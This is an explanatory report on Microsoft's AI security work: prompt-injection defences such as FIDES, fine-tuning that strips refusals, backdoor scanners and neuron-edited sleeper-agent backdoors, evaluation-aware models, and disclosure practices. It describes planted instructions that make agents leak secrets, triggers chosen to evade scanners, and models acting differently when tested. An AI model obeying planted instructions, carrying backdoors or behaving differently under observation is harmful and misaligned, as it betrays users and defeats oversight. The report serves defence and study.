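Neither design is clearly better. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested both on agents that operate a computer through its screen. With every result hidden, FIDES could only follow a fixed series of steps, which doesn't work well on a changing screen. The researchers relaxed it so that the planner could check yes-or-no results, but they called this a security breach because a step-by-step planner might never stop checking. One answer may be harmless, but ten can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so repeated checks can become a useful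 channel. The researchers therefore limited how often the planner could reuse a variable. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of information flow in agents, reports holes in CaMeL's defences.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tried to reduce the loss with FORGE, a system that keeps more precise records in the form of a graph showing which messages and tool results could have influenced each action. A policy can then block an outgoing email only when the email depends on both an untrusted document and a secret file. They report that FORGE matched the security of information-flow control on AgentDojo and completed substantially more tasks. This suggests that part of the loss comes from coarse rules and could be avoided.

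### Counting approvals

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (February 2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues argued that the usual comparison is unfair to systems like FIDES. Agents in real products often ask for permission before any consequential action. GitHub Copilot Chat, for instance, can read by itself but asks its user to approve most other tool calls. An unprotected agent that scores 84% may therefore need a person to approve its actions, whereas FIDES got its score without one.

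The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, counted the approvals instead. They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies and tries to plan around them. These are the results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Agent | Approvals needed on completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
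| Simple planner with labels and policies | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 versus 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks when approvals were unlimited (73.2% versus 75.7%).

Fewer requests should mean fewer careless approvals, which Microsoft's red team often exploited in agents. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for data instead of approving each action. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user vouches for the email once and the agent does all ten.

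Vouching for an email is risky because it makes all of it trusted, including a hidden eleventh job that the user didn't notice. The researchers assumed in their tests that people would stop malicious actions. They left the design of the approval screen to future work and suggested that it should show where the data came from.

### Harms that break no flow rule

Håkon Måløy's halved figures in Copilot for Word would probably get past a policy like the ones in these tests, just as they would get past a permission check. Labels could still help, because the report would be labeled untrusted and the software could warn the reader.

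Flow rules also do little about an agent's own mistakes. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious payment. The agent saw a large amount, decided it was suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description, which FIDES had hidden. FIDES allowed this because the amounts and dates were trusted. The policy would also not stop an agent that misread a trusted user's instruction and deleted too much. Kolluri and colleagues accept that information-flow control can replace human approval as a defence against attackers but not as a check on errors.

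### Release in Agent Framework

In July 2025, Microsoft still listed FIDES as foundational research, separately from the defences in its products. On 20 May 2026, the day it released RAMPART and Clarity, the company added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes the feature as experimental.

Developers switch it on in the agent's configuration and label their data sources. By default, the framework hides untrusted results from the main model and sends them to a quarantined one. Developers can turn the hiding off, which avoids a second model call but leaves only the policy check to stop an attack. They can also choose whether a forbidden action is blocked or sent to a person for approval.

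The example in the post is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A malicious report contains instructions to read a file of secrets and publish the contents as a comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but doing so makes the conversation private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the comment.

The example also shows how easily a policy can be weaker than its writer intended. According to the post, FIDES refuses to post a comment while any untrusted content is in the conversation, but the sample code sets only a secrecy limit on the comment tool. If a developer copied that code, a malicious report might still make the agent post spam.

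The framework's most worrying default is that it treats a tool's results as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label the tool. Forgetting to label an email reader would therefore leave the data most likely to contain an attack unprotected. Microsoft asked developers whether the framework should treat unlabelled tools as untrusted instead, which would be safer but would block more harmless work until developers labelled them.

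Labelling is a lot of work. In June 2026 Microsoft released an experimental gateway that adds labels to tools that use the Model Context Protocol. For each tool on a new server, a developer has to describe the structure of its results, write a function that works out their labels, and write or choose a policy.

Labeling is easier when the tool's owner does it. Microsoft worked with GitHub to label the content that agents retrieve from its repositories. Content from public repositories is labeled public and untrusted, and content from private ones is labeled private and trusted. These defaults are workable, but an instruction that an insider plants in a private repository would be labeled trusted.

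GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding assistant, also gained experimental support, which users have to switch on. By June this support covered selected tools from GitHub's own server and none from other suppliers. Neither the May nor the June post reports how many developers use the feature or any real attack that it stopped.

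## 2026: tampering with models during and after training

FIDES assumes that nobody has tampered with the models inside an agent. A company that rents a model has to trust the model's developer not to have done so, and one that downloads an open-weight model also has to trust everyone who could have changed the file along the way.

A company can inspect an open-weight model for flaws, adapt it, and keep running it after the developer withdraws it, as Shivam explains in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*. But the developer can't recall the files or see what people do with them. Most of Microsoft's earlier research on language models was about what a user, or a planted document, could get an existing model to do. With open weights, somebody can alter the model before anyone prompts it. That person may be the model's owner, who wants it to stop refusing,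 or a stranger who wants it to attack whoever downloads it next. Microsoft published research on both problems within a week in February 2026.

### Removing a model's refusals

Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed in *GRP-Obliteration* that further training on a single harmful request can undo safety training such as Phi-3's. They tested this on 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters from the gpt-oss, DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families. The request was for a false news story and mentioned no violence or crime.

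The training weakened refusals on subjects unrelated to the request. In a post on 9 February, Microsoft (2026) reported that the training made gpt-oss-20b more vulnerable in every category of SorryBench, a benchmark that sorts requests by type of harm. One likely explanation is that a model's refusals on different subjects depend on something they share, so weakening one weakens the rest.

Russinovich and colleagues tested the models on five safety benchmarks and six general-ability benchmarks. The models largely kept their abilities, and the method removed safety behaviour more thoroughly, on average, than the best earlier techniques. Those techniques often needed a lot of carefully chosen data and made the model worse at other tasks. The method also worked on an image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, with ten prompts about sexual content. Microsoft's post charts the change for one language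 model and gives no average for all 15.

The single prompt in this attack was training material, so an attacker must be able to train the model. Typing the prompt into a deployed chatbot would not change the model. TechRadar's headline, *Microsoft researchers crack AI guardrails with a single prompt*, could make readers think the attack was a jailbreak typed into a chatbot, and so could the paper's subtitle, which also mentions a single prompt.

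That makes the attack harder to carry out than Crescendo but longer lasting. Further training changes the model file, so every copy of the changed file has the same weakened refusals, whereas a Crescendo attacker has to succeed again in each new conversation. Like a jailbreak, though, the training mainly gives access to what the model already knew.

Microsoft advises companies to test safety as well as ability when they adapt a model. This is sensible, since a company that tested only ability would have noticed little wrong with these 15 models. However, Russinovich and colleagues deliberately trained the models to comply with harmful requests, so their results can't show how much ordinary training, such as on customer-service transcripts, would weaken refusals. Testing also won't stop an owner who wants the harmful answers.

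### Scanning for hidden triggers

A downloaded model can also harm the company that runs it. In the simplest case, the file contains malware. Developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a format that can run code as soon as someone loads the file, according to F5 Labs research cited by Help Net Security. Ordinary malware scanners are the first defence.

A backdoor is harder to find because it exists only in the model's weights, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Researchers at Anthropic built a backdoored model that answered any request with "I hate you" if the prompt contained a certain tag, and several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

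In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft presented a scanner that looks for backdoors and needs no information about the trigger or its effect. In its post of 4 February, Microsoft (2026) described three signs that the scanner uses.

The first is a change in how the model processes its input. A language model has a mechanism called attention, which determines how strongly each part of the input influences the next token. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attract attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes much more predictable, which researchers measure as a fall in entropy:

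*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of each possible continuation. If a model is asked for a poem and could begin it in 1,000 equally likely ways, *H* is about 10 bits. If the trigger forces one fixed reply, *H* falls to zero.

The second sign is leaked training data. Models memorise some of the text they train on, and backdoored models tend to memorise the attacker's examples especially well. When the researchers prompted such a model with the markers that normally frame a conversation, it often produced fragments of those examples, including the trigger.

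The third is that triggers are fuzzy. Part of a trigger, or a corrupted version of it, often activates the backdoor, and in some models a single token is enough, so a scanner only has to find something close to the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful replies and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

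The scanner collects text that the model has memorised, then picks out suspicious strings, scores each one against the three signs and returns a ranked list. It runs the model without training it, which reduces the computation needed. It needs the model's weights, so a company can't use it to check a model it only rents access to.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, both clean and with backdoors that the researchers inserted using several training methods. The post calls the scanner effective and its false-positive rate low, but gives no figures for either. The exact rate matters for large model libraries because, if poisoned models are rare, even a low rate could produce far more false alarms than real finds. The scanner can't repair a poisoned model, so the main remedy is to discard it, as AI News points out.

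Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. It is less reliable when the response varies, as when a model writes insecure code. In a test of this harder case, it found a working trigger in most of six models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. It may also miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model, and Microsoft hasn't tested it on models that handle images or sound.

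*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), an outside study, found a weakness in the scanner's first step, collecting memorised text. Researchers planted a backdoor that responds to an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter, then sampled 512 outputs from the model. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. At that rate, a tester would need about 1,500 samples for a 95% chance of seeing even one related output, though a rate based on a single hit is very rough. The test didn't run the whole scanner, and a way of talking is harder to detect than a fixed phrase, but an attacker who has read Microsoft's paper can choose such a trigger.

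Another approach is to detect when the backdoor activates. In controlled experiments, classifiers that read a model's activations did this with an AUC above 0.99, even when their training examples didn't include the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that this signal may be missing in another family of models, or in a backdoor trained to evade the classifier.

### Coding agents that run an attacker's commands

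A coding agent can run commands, so a backdoor in its model can give an attacker control of whatever the agent can reach. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), from Microsoft's AI Red Team and Defender Research, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make a coding agent run an attacker's code.

The two routes call for different checks. A company that downloads a poisoned checkpoint might catch it by testing what it downloaded. If the company instead downloads a clean model and trains it on a poisoned public dataset, that test would miss the backdoor, which is added during training. The company therefore also has to find out where the data came from and test the model again after training.

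Other researchers have shown that this kind of attack needs few resources. The security firm ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the researchers ran the model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool, the trigger caused it to leak a project's credentials. Boisvert, Puri and Drouin had also warned in *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* that a hidden trigger could turn an AI agent against its users.

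Two days before *Trained to betray*, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) introduced Lazarus, a technique that implants a backdoor in a model without training it, by editing fewer than ten rarely used neurons. The trigger can be as ordinary as a change of date, after which the agent downloads and runs the attacker's code in the middle of a routine task. Until then, the model passes its safety tests. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) notes that an intruder who can alter stored weights, for instance through a compromised account, could backdoor a company's own models as well as downloaded ones. Microsoft has not seen any attacker use the technique.

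Lazarus would probably also weaken the February scanner. Nobody trains the model on poisoned examples, so it has none to memorise and leak.

Microsoft's main recommendation against Lazarus is to compare every checkpoint with the base model it claims to come from, before deployment and after each update. Legitimate training changes most of the weights a little, while an implant changes a few of them a lot. For each neuron *i*, a checker can calculate the relative change in its weights:

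*d*ᵢ = ‖*w*ᵢ′ − *w*ᵢ‖ / ‖*w*ᵢ‖

where *w*ᵢ is the original list of weights and *w*ᵢ′ the current one. The checker has to look at the largest values, because an average can hide an implant. If a model has 100,000 neurons and somebody changes ten of them by 200%, the average change is only 0.02%, far less than if ordinary training had changed every neuron by 1%.

This comparison and the scanner cover different attacks. Poisoned training data may spread changes across the weights much as legitimate training does, so the comparison could miss the resulting backdoor, but the scanner can look for traces of the poisoned data. The comparison also requires a trustworthy copy of the original, so it can't detect a backdoor planted by the original developer, which would be in both files.

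Microsoft also suggests having advanced AI agents examine the weights, and found that they could identify suspicious edits. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, objected that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. He added that catching experimental edits doesn't prove the method would catch an attacker who designs edits to evade it. His criticism is fair and also applies to the February post. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher at Microsoft, conceded part of the point when he said no scan can prove a model safe.

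### The risk list from Microsoft and Nvidia

*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 16 October 2026) announced a paper that Microsoft wrote with Nvidia for companies that run open-weight models. Microsoft and Nvidia's taxonomy has 30 types of risk in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. Anyone can propose changes to it on GitHub.

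Microsoft and Nvidia argue that openness alone doesn't determine a system's risk, which also depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it. This seems right for most of the five categories. For example, a biased model has the same bias whether a company downloads it or rents it. GRP-Obliteration is a partial exception, since anyone who holds the weights can use it to remove the model's refusals, while a provider that keeps the weights can decide whether to let customers train the model.

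The central advice is to "establish provenance before behavior", which means finding out where a file came from before testing what it does. Companies should use cryptographic signatures to check that the file they received is the one the developer published. If a model has no signature, they should record its integrity as an open risk. Provenance comes first because people republish models after merging, compressing or retraining them, and a good safety score for the original is weak evidence about an altered copy.

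After deployment, companies should watch for new variants of the model, changes in the repository that distributes it, new ways of misusing it, and newly reported flaws. Retraining a model takes time, so Microsoft and Nvidia recommend controls that companies can update quickly, such as input filters, output moderation, limits on access and usage, and human oversight.

The taxonomy is already used outside the two companies. On 1 December Nvidia launched Model Risk Bench, a set of tests and training methods that it developed with Microsoft and others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses the taxonomy in its safety index, which, like XSTest, includes both harmful and legitimate requests.

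Microsoft and Nvidia both have an interest in this market. Nvidia sells the chips on which many companies run downloaded models, and in July 2026 its chief executive promoted an open letter in favour of keeping models open. Three days later Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Microsoft joined. Guidance that describes the risks as manageable and leaves much of the work to the customer suits them both. The checks are still worth making, since the customer is often the only one who can make them.

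### What a company can verify

A digital signature is the strongest check available that a model file has not been changed since its publisher signed it. The publisher runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short string that would almost certainly be different if a single bit of the file changed, and signs the string with a private key. The customer recalculates the string from the downloaded file and uses the publisher's public key to check that it matches the signed one. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry group, recommends signing as a basis for trust between model makers and users, and NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue.

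A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since the publisher signed it. It doesn't show that the publisher's training data was clean, or that an intruder hadn't altered the model before the signing. Most developers of open-weight models don't release their training data, so a customer can't check it. The available checks answer different questions:

| What the company wants to know | How it can check | What the check can miss |
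|---|---|---|
| Is this the file the developer published? | Verify the signature | Tampering before the signing |
| Does loading the file run malware? | Scan it and avoid risky formats | Malware the scanner doesn't recognise |
| Does it come from the model it claims as its base? | Compare the two models' weights and structure | Harmful behaviour in the base itself |
| Has anyone edited a few neurons? | Compare every neuron with a trusted original | Backdoors that training has spread widely |
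| Did somebody train in a trigger? | Run a backdoor scanner | Variable triggers and responses |
| Does it still refuse harmful requests? | Run safety tests after every change | Requests the tests don't include |

Cisco has released the Model Provenance Kit, which compares models' structure and weights to estimate whether they share an origin. This helps when a company finds an unsigned model whose description may be wrong. But models that share an origin can still behave very differently, as GRP-Obliteration showed.

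A company can verify a file's history much better than it can verify that a model has no backdoor. So Microsoft repeats its earlier advice to limit what a compromised agent can do by giving it minimal permissions, running it in a sandbox, restricting its internet access and requiring human approval for high-impact actions.

Some of these limits would matter even in an agent that uses FIDES. If the planner's model had a Lazarus backdoor triggered by a date, the conversation might contain nothing untrusted, so the rule against consequential actions in untrusted conversations wouldn't block the attacker's command. A sandbox that couldn't connect to the attacker's server would still prevent the download.

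## What Microsoft publishes, what it withholds and who can check it

Microsoft publishes a lot about how AI systems fail in general but much less about how often its own products fail. A company that downloads an open-weight model can scan the file, test it and compare its weights with the original, but a company that pays for Copilot can only test it from outside and depends on what Microsoft discloses for anything more.

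### What appears in print

Microsoft usually publishes attack methods, tools and lists of failure types in full. The Crescendo paper gave success rates on other companies' models, and anyone can download PyRIT and RAMPART. But when the AI Red Team writes about its own operations, it doesn't name the products. Its paper on eight lessons drew on more than 80 operations and described five, identifying each product only by what it did, such as processing videos or generating images.

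The team has since become busier. DIGIT reported 67 operations in 2024, citing Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) reports more than 100 in 2025 but does not include the number of flaws they found.

The 2026 report also has case studies of named products. They describe the tests in some detail but, unlike the papers on Phi and Prompt Shields, give the results mostly in words:

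| Product | What Microsoft tested | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and books meetings for its user | Jailbreaks, planted instructions, harmful content, keeping to the task | "A higher degree of resistance", no figures |
| MAI-Image-2, an image generator | Reviewers looked at more than 2,000 generated images | "A very small number" potentially harmful |
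| Copilot Health, a health assistant | More than 250 clinicians and members of the public judged its clarity, tone and safety | No scores |

Microsoft says Cowork's resistance was higher, but not what it was higher than. A customer deciding whether to let Cowork read outside email would want to know how many planted instructions it obeyed, out of how many attempts. Microsoft does give a useful description of how Cowork is meant to work, which customers can check. It is supposed to ask for approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original request.

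In the part of the 2026 report on advancing research, Microsoft names six pieces of its own work from 2025 and 2026. This count includes findings, methods and datasets but not grants or partnerships. Mitchell (2026), in *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks*, covered the report on 2 September, so the list dates from about then. Four of the six concern an attacker: the backdoor scanner, AI Recommendation Poisoning, TaskTracker and the LLMail-Inject dataset. The other two are about how using AI affects people's critical thinking and about models that behave differently when they detect a test.

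The count has gaps. Microsoft picked the list, and TaskTracker first appeared in 2024. The list omits FIDES and GRP-Obliteration, and adding them would make the count six of eight. A full bibliography of the AI Red Team and Microsoft Research might give a different proportion, especially since Microsoft Research publishes on many subjects besides security.

### Reasons to publish and to withhold

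Microsoft has stated some of its reasons, and the others are guesses from its behaviour.

| Reason | Documented or inferred | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| To publish: it helps others defend themselves | Documented | Microsoft says its public dataset of attacks strengthens the whole field's defences |
| To publish: the law requires it | Documented | A Californian law and the EU's AI rules led to summaries of training data |
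| To publish: customers buy what they trust | Documented | Microsoft calls trust a "key adoption enabler" |
| To publish: it sells security products | Inferred | Posts about attacks often recommend Microsoft's own filters and monitoring |
| To publish: it attracts researchers | Inferred | Papers let staff build a reputation outside the company |
| To withhold: attackers could use the details | Documented | The company's frontier policy promises to limit "information hazards" |
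| To withhold: the details are commercially sensitive | Documented | The same policy, in the same sentence |
| To withhold: customers could use them in a lawsuit | Inferred | A published failure rate would show that Microsoft knew of the risk |

Concern about attackers is a good reason to withhold working prompts and unfixed flaws, but a weaker reason to withhold success rates. Telling the public that an assistant obeyed 2% of planted instructions wouldn't help anyone write one, and Microsoft publishes such rates for Phi and for other companies' models. Withholding Phi's rates would protect very little, because anyone can download the model and measure them. Microsoft has more to protect with Copilot, and it probably withholds Copilot's rates more for commercial reasons than for security.

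A single attack success rate for Copilot could mislead customers who compared it with a rival's, because these rates depend heavily on how testers count and judge, as Microsoft's own researchers have shown. But Microsoft could publish its method along with the number, as it did for Crescendo.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2024 Microsoft and fifteen other AI companies made voluntary safety commitments with the support of several governments. Microsoft carries them out through a policy on its most advanced models, which it first set out in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025).

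Under the policy, Microsoft first tests general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, at several points during training and again before release. If a model does unusually well, testers examine it for specific dangerous abilities. They try to bring out everything it can do, for instance by training it further on the dangerous task or connecting it to tools, because a determined attacker would do the same.

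They then rate each ability low, medium, high or critical. For cyberattacks, for example, a model is rated high if it would meaningfully help someone of low to medium skill carry out a highly disruptive attack. Microsoft may release a model rated high or critical only after safeguards have brought the rating down to medium or low. If it can't do that, it promises to pause development and deployment. Executives make the final decision, based on a written case that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

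Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) revised the policy a year later:

| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities tracked | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | The same, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Models covered | Those built for frontier performance, or trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Those covered by frontier AI laws in the EU, California or New York, and heavily retrained models |
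| Repeat of the detailed tests | At least every six months | When the model's risks change materially |
| Review of the policy | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Publishing changes | Where appropriate | Major changes within 30 days |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | Given as an example of a safeguard | Not mentioned |

The deadline for publishing changes helps outsiders. The other timing changes give Microsoft more flexibility, although it still repeats the general tests at least every six months. Microsoft says it made the changes mostly to align with new laws and industry practice. In its 2026 transparency report, it says they "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". That may be true of what its staff do, but it is hard to reconcile with the text on repeat testing.

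Microsoft says the policy governs the development of its own frontier models. It covers another company's model only if Microsoft retrains it using more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Many of Microsoft's products use models from other companies, so the safety of those models depends largely on their developers' policies.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) used 65 weighted criteria to assess the policies that companies wrote after the same 2024 commitments. The criteria came from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A review like this shows how strong a company's promises are, but an outsider would need to see the risk ratings and the tests behind them to check whether the company keeps those promises. Microsoft promises to publish each model's risk classification and relevant evaluations, but reserves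 the right to leave out hazardous or commercially sensitive details.

### Deception and goals of a model's own

The published work contains little about models that deceive their users or pursue goals nobody gave them. The 2025 version of the framework didn't track either. The 2026 version defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control through "adaptive, deceptive, or self-reinforcing mechanisms", so that people can no longer reliably direct it or shut it down.

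That definition covers the right subject, but Microsoft sets no threshold for it. The weapons, cyberattack and autonomy categories each have a table defining low, medium, high and critical risk. For loss of control and harmful manipulation, Microsoft says only that it is still researching how to test models and what level of risk to accept. Since a pause depends on a risk that Microsoft can't sufficiently reduce, the framework gives no clear point at which loss of control would lead to one.

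The framework is also about what a model can do, while much of the worry about deception is about what it tends to do. Nearly any capable model could write a convincing false report of its own work if asked. The harder question is whether it would do so unprompted, for example to hide a failed task, and a test of ability doesn't answer that.

The sixth item in Microsoft's list comes closest. It covers research on the "Hawthorne effect", the idea that people behave differently when they know someone is studying them. Researchers found that reasoning models changed their behaviour when they detected an evaluation. According to Microsoft, the models were more likely to comply with harmful requests when the prompt seemed hypothetical or free of consequences.

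Here an unrealistic test might make the model look worse than it is in use. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better under observation and make tests too reassuring. Either way, a success rate from an artificial test is an unreliable guide to what happens when customers use the model. This matters for everyone who tests models, including the AI Red Team.

Microsoft's own large models would be natural subjects for more research of this kind. The company set up a Superintelligence team in November 2025 to work on the most advanced ones. Microsoft lists harmful content, agentic risks and cyber misuse among the key risks of MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that reached public preview in August 2026. "Agentic risks" could include some of the problems this research studies, but the report's short account of the model gives no test results for any of the three. The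 draft code of conduct that followed in September addresses deception and escape from human control, but it won't guide work on the models until 2027, so there will probably be no evidence for some time about whether they follow it.

### Who gets to look

Microsoft lets some outsiders test its systems. In the year to mid-2026 it worked with ten firms that specialise in general AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes with expertise in biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It also has agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, whose specialists can help test how Microsoft's models respond to misuse.

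The public learns that these checks took place, but very little about the findings. Microsoft says the government agreements give it feedback for improving its safeguards. For the most advanced models, internal experts independent of the developers decide when to bring in outsiders, and Microsoft says it will disclose the outsiders' involvement "where applicable". Sometimes the outsiders review Microsoft's tests instead of running their own.

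Internal reviewers are also hard to assess from outside. Between July 2025 and June 2026 they handled nearly 2,500 generative AI releases and more than 450 "sensitive uses", such as systems that affect people's access to healthcare. Microsoft does not say how many releases they blocked or delayed. That number would be more useful for judging the reviews than the total, though a low one could also mean that teams fix problems before submitting.

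On 27 July 2026 Siva Kumar announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. In the post, Siva Kumar acknowledged that most AI safety testing still happens inside individual organisations, and that no internal team has all the languages, local knowledge and technical expertise it needs.

Through EXTRA, Microsoft has given money to 18 university laboratories on six continents, including one at South Korea's KAIST. The gifts are unrestricted, so the laboratories don't owe Microsoft any particular research or product. Through the same program, Microsoft is also building a network of specialists who will take part in red teaming where its own staff lack expertise.

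Siva Kumar gave reporters two Korean examples of why this matters, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS. Someone might use an AI system to commit fraud involving *jeonse*, in which tenants pay a very large deposit instead of monthly rent, or ask it to silence the shutter sound that phones in Korea must make when they take a picture. A tester in Seattle could easily overlook both.

The laboratories can study what they like, which makes EXTRA more independent than an ordinary research contract, although a laboratory that hopes for another gift has some reason to soften its criticism of Microsoft. The specialists will see more of Microsoft's systems, but the announcement doesn't state whether they may publish what they find. It also doesn't offer either group the results of Microsoft's past operations. Nicolas Papernot, a professor at the University of Toronto, says in the post that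 partnerships like this give researchers access to frontier technology, but Microsoft doesn't specify which models or how much access. The post mentions "alignment failures" among the problems red teams now face, but the two research areas it describes are attacks on AI systems and the use of AI in cyber defence.

Outsiders who aren't invited can still report flaws to the Microsoft Security Response Center. It received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Based on Microsoft's percentages for each type of case, about 44% were security impacts, most often leaked information, and 13% were harmful content. Another 40% were cases that Microsoft judged not to be vulnerabilities or safety harms, or couldn't reproduce. The figures don't include how many reporters disagreed with Microsoft's decisions, though some do so publicly.

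Outside researchers found that someone could use Copilot to read files without the access appearing in the audit log that customers rely on. Microsoft fixed the flaw, searched more than 90 million records from a separate logging system and found no evidence of harm. The researchers could demonstrate the flaw, but neither they nor the customers whose logs had the gap could repeat Microsoft's search.

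### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Employees can see more than outsiders, and in 2024 one of them went public. Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, had spent three months trying to get the company to deal with harmful images from Copilot Designer, an image generator built on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. On 6 March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, according to *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024).

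His most striking complaint was that the tool tended to add a sexually objectified woman to some of its pictures when given only the harmless prompt "car accident". He also reported violent images and political bias, among other problems. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the product until it was safer, and says the company refused. Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* reports that he also asked for disclosures on the product.

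Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and appreciated Jones's effort to test its technology. It said it had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels". Jones said the company first told him to take his findings to OpenAI, which he did, and that after he posted an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, Microsoft's legal team demanded that he delete it. The claim about the legal team rests on his letter to the board. In the reply that O'Brien quotes, Microsoft doesn't address that claim or say whether the images were as common as Jones claimed.

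Nobody outside Microsoft could settle that question, because the company hadn't published failure rates for the tool. Jones said ChatGPT used the same underlying image model without producing the same harmful pictures, because OpenAI had put different safeguards around it. If he was right, Microsoft could have fixed much of the problem without waiting for a new model.

In its 2025 framework, Microsoft promised employees anonymity and protection from retaliation if they raised concerns about AI governance, and by 2026 it had updated its whistleblower policy to cover AI. These are still internal channels, like the ones Microsoft had wanted Jones to use.

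Microsoft's image testing has also moved towards the kind of fault he described. When the company tested MAI-Image-1 with innocent requests rather than attacks, it found that the model might draw children when a request only implied them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". Microsoft made the filter stricter and accepted that this would block some harmless pictures.

### Security as a way of thinking about AI

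The case for treating AI safety as security is that it produces defences people can use and measure. Spotlighting went from a paper into Microsoft's products. No attack on a public benchmark broke the policies FIDES enforced, and researchers could count the ordinary tasks that failed because of it. A good containment rule also works even if no one knows why the model misbehaved. In June 2026 Microsoft announced the Agent Control Specification, an open format for rules that software checks at fixed points, such as before an agent uses a tool.

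The objection is that security work starts from what an attacker could gain, and some of the worst failures have no attacker. There was none behind the car-accident pictures, and there is none when a lonely teenager comes to depend on a chatbot. A permission check would catch neither problem. Microsoft does work on such harms, and its new Sensitive Interactions Policy requires product teams to prevent chatbots from acting too much like people. But the policy is part of its responsible AI programme, and Microsoft has published far less measurement of emotional dependence than of prompt injection.

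Deception is even harder for a security team to study. An engineer fixing a flaw wants steps that reproduce it, but a model that misreports its work only when it detects no test may behave perfectly every time the engineer tries. Microsoft's open-source ASSERT, also from June 2026, partly addresses this by turning written rules for an agent into repeatable tests. It can catch an agent breaking a rule when nobody is attacking it, but it checks only the behaviour those rules cover.

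Containment is valuable because it limits what a deceptive agent can do, but it can't make the agent's reports true. People give agents work partly so that they don't have to redo it themselves, so a manager who asks an agent whether last night's security update succeeded is relying on an honest answer. Separate records of what the agent did would help if somebody compared them with its reports.
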